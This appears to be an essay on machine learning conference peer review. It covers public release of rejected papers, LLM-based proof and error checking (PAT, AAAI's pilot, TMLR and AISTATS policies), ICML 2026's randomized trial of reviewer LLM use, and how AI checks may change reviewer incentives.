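ICLR's program chairs defend publishing authors' names on rejected papers by saying that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to stand behind it whatever the outcome. In Rao and colleagues' survey, 72% of those who answered a question added late thought that releasing rejected papers could deter careless AI-generated submissions. Some authors said they don't submit unfinished work to ICLR because it releases rejected papers, which reduces its reviewers' workload.

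Fully open review may also deter authors from submitting good papers. In a survey of authors, 28% said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences. More than half of those who gave a reason feared resubmission bias, where reviewers at the next conference find the rejection and mark the paper down. When asked to rank the effects of releasing rejected papers, 42% ranked this bias first.

There is some evidence that a public rejection can hurt a paper's chances at the next conference. In a 2021 experiment by Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues, novice reviewers scored a paper about 0.8 points lower on a ten-point scale when they were told that another conference had rejected it. Some survey respondents reported receiving word-for-word copies of their old ICLR reviews after substantially rewriting the paper. Two NeurIPS committees disagreed about nearly a quarter of the papers they both reviewed, so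 many public rejections are partly bad luck, yet they can still count against the paper when it is resubmitted.

TMLR has a gentler policy, under which rejected submissions stay online anonymously unless the authors choose to reveal their names. Authors who do so can no longer submit a revised version to the journal.

A public rejection can still help the next reviewer if it records a specific error. If one committee finds a false lemma and the authors resubmit the paper unchanged, a reviewer who can read the old review does not have to find the error again. The old scores are much less useful because they mostly pass on the previous reviewers' opinions. A conference could ask authors to declare any mathematical errors that earlier reviewers reported and explain how they fixed them or why the reviewers were mistaken, without disclosing the scores or the decision. Authors could leave out errors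 reported at a conference with closed reviews, but reviewers could check declarations about ICLR submissions against the public reviews.

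## Can AI do the checking?

AI systems can now search a paper for errors for less than a dollar, and they find many that reviewers miss. They also report errors that are not there, so someone still has to check each reported error. Authors have a good reason to do that before they submit, but reviewers have little more reason to do it than to read the proof.

### Two ways to check a proof

The simpler way is to ask an LLM to list a paper's mistakes. This works on any paper and covers the text, tables and experiments as well as the mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses. Checking a long proof can take more text than a model can handle at once, and running the model repeatedly finds more errors but also multiplies the false alarms. If each run lists ten problems and has a 10% chance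 of including the critical error, somebody has to sort through about 100 problems to find it.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) is designed to avoid both weaknesses. One LLM divides the paper into parts, such as theory and experiments, and assigns more computing to the difficult ones. Other LLMs examine each part closely, with access to the whole paper. A final LLM merges their findings, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to nonexistent papers or theorems.

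The other way is formal verification. A person or an LLM rewrites the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. An LLM did the rewriting in She and Wang's work on three statistics papers.

Kingma and Ba's convergence proof for Adam relied on the optimizer's effective step size never increasing, which is false. Writing the proof in Lean would have exposed the error, because they would have had to state that claim separately and prove it.

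Lean checks only the formal statement, though, which may differ from the one in the paper. If someone formalized the Adam theorem with the added assumption that the effective step never grows, Lean could accept the proof, and readers might take that as support for the original claim. A reviewer would therefore have to compare the formal theorem and its definitions with the paper. This might take an hour, while checking a long appendix might take two days.

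Formal verification covers only a small part of a typical machine learning paper, which proposes a method, tests it on benchmarks and adds a theorem about an idealized case. A proof checker such as Lean can establish whether the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit the neural networks in the experiments or whether the paper compares its method with well-tuned alternatives. A verified proof could also make a theorem that adds little to the paper look more impressive. No major machine learning conference appears to require formal proofs, and the conferences' own trials of AI checking have all used LLMs that read papers.

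### How many errors do LLMs catch?

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues tested PAT on SPOT, a collection of papers with errors that led to published corrections or retractions. They used the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with faulty equations or proofs, which contained 29 errors. A single call to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model found 16 of the errors (55%), and PAT, using the same model, found 26 (90%). In a paper on Banach spaces, the single call missed a false claim, while PAT produced a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

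The test included only 29 errors, so PAT's true detection rate could be from about 74% to 96%. The corrections are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI review system that AAAI used for its 2026 conference. An LLM planted 783 errors of five kinds in papers from the previous year's conference, and another LLM judged whether each review had caught the error.

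| Kind of error | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by AAAI's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |

Neither test counted false alarms, so a system that objected to every line would score 100% on both. But the human baseline is low. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw the experimenters had inserted.

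### The AAAI pilot

AAAI's system reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review in less than a day. It worked in five stages, one for each kind of error in the table, and could run Python code to test calculations. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The reviews carried a label, gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

Each review cost less than $1, and OpenAI donated the computing. At that price, ICML could have checked all its 2026 submissions for under $25,000. Paying reviewers $1,000 per review would have cost $91 million.

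Biswas and colleagues then asked authors, reviewers and chairs to rate individual reviews. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human reviews. The table compares the average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about the review | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| It identified technical errors | AI higher by 0.67 |
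| It raised points the respondent had not considered | AI higher by 0.61 |
| It was thorough | AI higher by 0.48 |
| It overemphasized minor issues | AI higher by 0.38 |
| It contained technical errors | AI higher by 0.22 |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI higher by 0.11 |

Respondents therefore thought the AI reviews found more errors but also made more errors themselves. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than other respondents did, which is a reason for caution. Authors at NeurIPS 2022 gave much higher ratings to reviews that favoured their papers, and an AI review without a recommendation has no verdict for them to resent. Raters at NeurIPS also preferred padded reviews, and many people found AAAI's AI reviews too long.

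Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. That could mean most of the reported errors were minor, or that reviewers did not look into them.

### Checks that only authors see

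Google has offered PAT to authors before the submission deadline at four conferences, starting with STOC in November 2025. ICML followed in January 2026, when the tool processed roughly 4,500 papers in about half an hour each. NeurIPS (2026) announced its programme in April, and ICLR's programme ran from September 11 to 18. Reviewers and chairs cannot see the results.

| Authors' answers | STOC | ICML |
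|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 56% | 65% |
| Learned of a significant gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |

Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues explain in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the last figure for ICML, 35.4%, covers only authors whose papers contained theory. One ICML author learned that a proof was not rigorous and received possible repairs. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues quote feedback from another author about a bug that had gone unnoticed for months and took seven or eight pages of new technical content to fix.

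Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues think the ICML figure is higher than STOC's because machine learning authors write less rigorous proofs. If so, the figure supports the worry about unchecked mathematics, since many of these papers would have reached reviewers with the gap still in them without the tool. But at most 19% of the ICML papers had an author who answered the survey, and people who had just repaired a proof had more reason to answer. If the tool had found no such gaps in the other papers, the share would be about 7%. A gap that takes an hour to fix may also be a missing assumption rather than a false theorem.

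The two accounts of the ICML survey also differ. The retrospective reports 869 responses, with 73.3% finding the feedback very or mostly helpful. The later paper reports 733 responses and 90.7%. Both report 35.4% for gaps in theory.

### Official reviews of soundness

The AI reviews that TMLR introduced in July 2026 cover only soundness, which leaves people to judge whether anyone would be interested in the paper.

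AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, is doing something similar for its 2027 meeting. Under its *Call for Papers*, every submission gets an AI review of its factual correctness, which reviewers cannot see while they write their own reviews. Authors received the AI review on November 16, 2026, at the start of the author response, and reviewers and area chairs could see it during the discussion that followed. This order keeps the AI review from shaping the human ones and lets authors answer it before others discuss it. Decisions are due in January 2027, so it is too early for results.

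### The ICML 2026 experiment

Many reviewers already use LLMs on their own. ICML 2026 tested whether allowing this makes a difference by comparing a ban on LLMs with the looser policy described earlier, which still did not let reviewers use LLMs to judge the work.

Kim, Deng and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban.

| | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
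|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length, about 7%, is too large to be due to chance. The researchers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy and compared reviews of the same paper. Scores and confidence were again almost identical, and reviews by reviewers allowed to use LLMs were about 5.5% longer.

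This measures the effect of the rule, which many reviewers broke. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a prohibited use. ICML had excluded the reviewers it caught, so the true figures are probably higher.

How much we can learn about LLMs from this result depends on how much the rule changed reviewers' behaviour. In the within-paper comparison, the difference in scores was very unlikely to exceed 0.07 points in either direction. According to the survey, LLM use was about 69 percentage points higher under the looser policy, which would limit the average effect of LLMs to about 0.1 points per review. But a program that detects AI-written text classified 48% of the randomized reviewers' reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser policy. If the rule changed LLM use in only 13% of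 reviews, LLMs could have moved the scores in those reviews by half a point without the experiment detecting it.

The study did not count the errors reviewers found, but the confidence scores give a hint because they cover how carefully reviewers checked the mathematics. In the survey, 41% of reviewers under the looser policy said they had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the rules did not mention. Most LLM users also said it had made them more confident. Yet the randomized groups reported the same confidence on average, so being allowed to use an LLM did not lead reviewers to claim more careful checking.

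NeurIPS is running a more controlled trial for 2026. It randomly assigns volunteers to review each paper without help, with an LLM they can question freely, or with an LLM and structured guidance. Area chairs will rate the reviews without knowing how each was produced. The trial would be more informative about how well reviewers check mathematics if some of the papers contained known errors.

### Who judges the false alarms?

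*Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) warns that the tool may flag correct statements and miss real flaws. More than a third of authors at STOC and ICML did not consider the feedback mostly grounded. Deng and colleagues found that the AI reviewers they tested were less accurate than humans and prone to inventing problems.

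Even an accurate checker produces many false alarms when serious errors are rare. Suppose one in ten of ICML's roughly 2,900 proof-based papers has a broken main proof, and an LLM catches 90% of these but also reports a fatal error in 10% of the sound papers. It would flag 261 broken papers and 261 sound ones, so half of its reports would be wrong.

A specialist would then have to examine 522 reports, which would take about 1,000 hours at two hours each. Reading every proof would take 46,000 hours at two days per paper. AI checking therefore saves most of the work in this example, but only if the conference finds someone to do the rest.

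The best evidence that the reports are worth a specialist's time comes from outside machine learning. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They found that 60.0% of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three standards, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best-rated human reviewer.

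The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human had. The comparison somewhat favours AI because the researchers limited it to five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained nearly nine, including minor ones. The scientists also identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in AI reviews, such as not knowing a subfield's conventions and losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files. Losing track of material could matter a great deal when a proof spans a long appendix.

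### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors?

In the same study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. This similarity is a serious problem for checking because the reviewers can miss the same errors. If four checkers each miss a particular error 25% of the time, all four miss it 0.4% of the time when they work independently, but 25% of the time when they all rely on one model with the same blind spots.

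Reviews of the same ICLR paper are already becoming more alike. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used an LLM to extract the problems each reviewer raised. The average overlap between two reviews of a paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviewers listed slightly more problems each, but a third review added only 5.5 new ones on average, down from 6.1.

LLM use probably explains part of this. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. However, overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, though some reviewers may have used LLMs in ways that left no trace in their writing.

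Several reviewers independently finding the same broken lemma would be useful confirmation, but a second report from the same model adds little to the first. If three reviewers use the same model and raise the same objection, an area chair may give it more weight than it deserves.

The results also change with the model. Gusev cites a study by Jizhou Guo (2026) showing that different versions and families of LLMs criticize different things, so an author who resubmits an unchanged paper may receive a different list of errors. Checks may also vary within one conference, as ICLR warned that papers submitted to PAT in the last day or two might receive less computing. AAAI and Google don't ask their systems for scores, which avoids a worse form of instability.

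AI reviewers also differ from people in where they look. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) cites Gusev's report that LLM reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from the appendix. In its sample of actual ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms drawn from the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a bias that reviewers should correct for. It could still help with unchecked mathematics, because most long proofs are in the appendix, which human reviewers are not required to read. But if longer appendices attract more objections, authors have a reason to leave out steps of their proofs.

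### Would reviewers stop reading?

According to Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, a detection company estimated that AI wrote 21% of ICLR 2026's reviews in full. Some reviewers who used LLMs at ICML said the result did not feel fully their own, and one said an LLM may have influenced the final judgment. But of the LLM users who answered, 38% said they became more engaged and 9% said less.

Even conscientious reviewers might check less if they know that a machine has already looked. In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, a reviewer weighs the cost of checking a proof, *c*, against the benefit, *b*. If a machine catches a share *r* of the errors, a human check is useful only for the rest, so its benefit falls to (1 − *r*)*b*. The chance that each of four reviewers skips the proof, *q*, is then given by

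*q*³ = *c*/((1 − *r*)*b*),

and an error escapes if both the machine and all four reviewers miss it, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*⁴. The table assumes that checking costs half of what a reviewer gains from it, that a person who checks always finds the error, and that someone acts on every correct report.

| Errors the machine catches | Chance that each reviewer checks | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
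| None | 21% | 40% |
| 25% | 13% | 44% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 76% | 0% | 24% |
| 90% | 0% | 10% |

In this model, a weak checker lowers the share of errors caught, because reviewers check less and the checker doesn't catch enough to compensate. A checker that catches more than 60% of errors is better than none, even though nobody else reads the proof. AAAI's system caught 76% of the planted correctness errors, but it could catch a smaller share of natural ones.

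The model doesn't account for the fact that an AI report can direct a reviewer to the doubtful step and so make checking less work. AISTATS hides the AI review to keep reviewers from copying it, but the model suggests that they may still leave the mathematics to the AI because they know its review is coming.

### Who would act on a machine's report?

Authors have the strongest reason to check their proofs with AI, because they know the proofs best and an error that a reviewer finds later could lead to rejection. This reason is weaker if they don't have time to fix the error. ICML's PAT programme ended two days before the full-paper deadline, and ICLR's ended a week before. An author who learns that the main lemma is false can withdraw, weaken the theorem or submit anyway, knowing that reviewers will not see the AI's report and may not read the appendix.

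Some authors may be unable to judge a report. An editor at TMLR offered to talk with the people behind ten papers that the journal was about to desk-reject, and found that most could not explain what they had submitted.

Private checks also change the papers that reviewers receive. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues warn that removing obvious mistakes can make a weak paper look stronger. If authors and the conference use the same model, the errors that remain will mostly be ones the model cannot find, so running it again will add little. Jessica Hullman argues more generally that authors can game any automated rule that directs reviewers' attention, so conferences should state the assumptions behind the checks they adopt.

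Reviewers gain little by investigating an error reported by AI. If the report is a false alarm, checking it wastes an afternoon, and repeating it unchecked will lead the authors to complain. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues suggest that some reviewers will defend a wrong AI-generated point during the author response to avoid admitting where it came from. They recommend letting authors mark such points for further examination. Authors could mark correct points too, so someone else would have to decide whether each marked point is right.

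A report of a fatal error helps area chairs decide on a paper, but they handle many papers and often lack the expertise to judge a proof. They could send an unresolved report to one named specialist with a narrow question, such as whether Lemma 3 holds without the missing assumption. The specialist could not leave the question to other reviewers, and the area chair would notice if no answer came.

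Authors at AISTATS have a reason to answer the report because they know that reviewers and area chairs will see it. A conference could extend this by publishing the remaining objections and the authors' answers with each accepted paper. Researchers about to build on a lemma would then know which step to check, and they would have more reason than any reviewer to do so.
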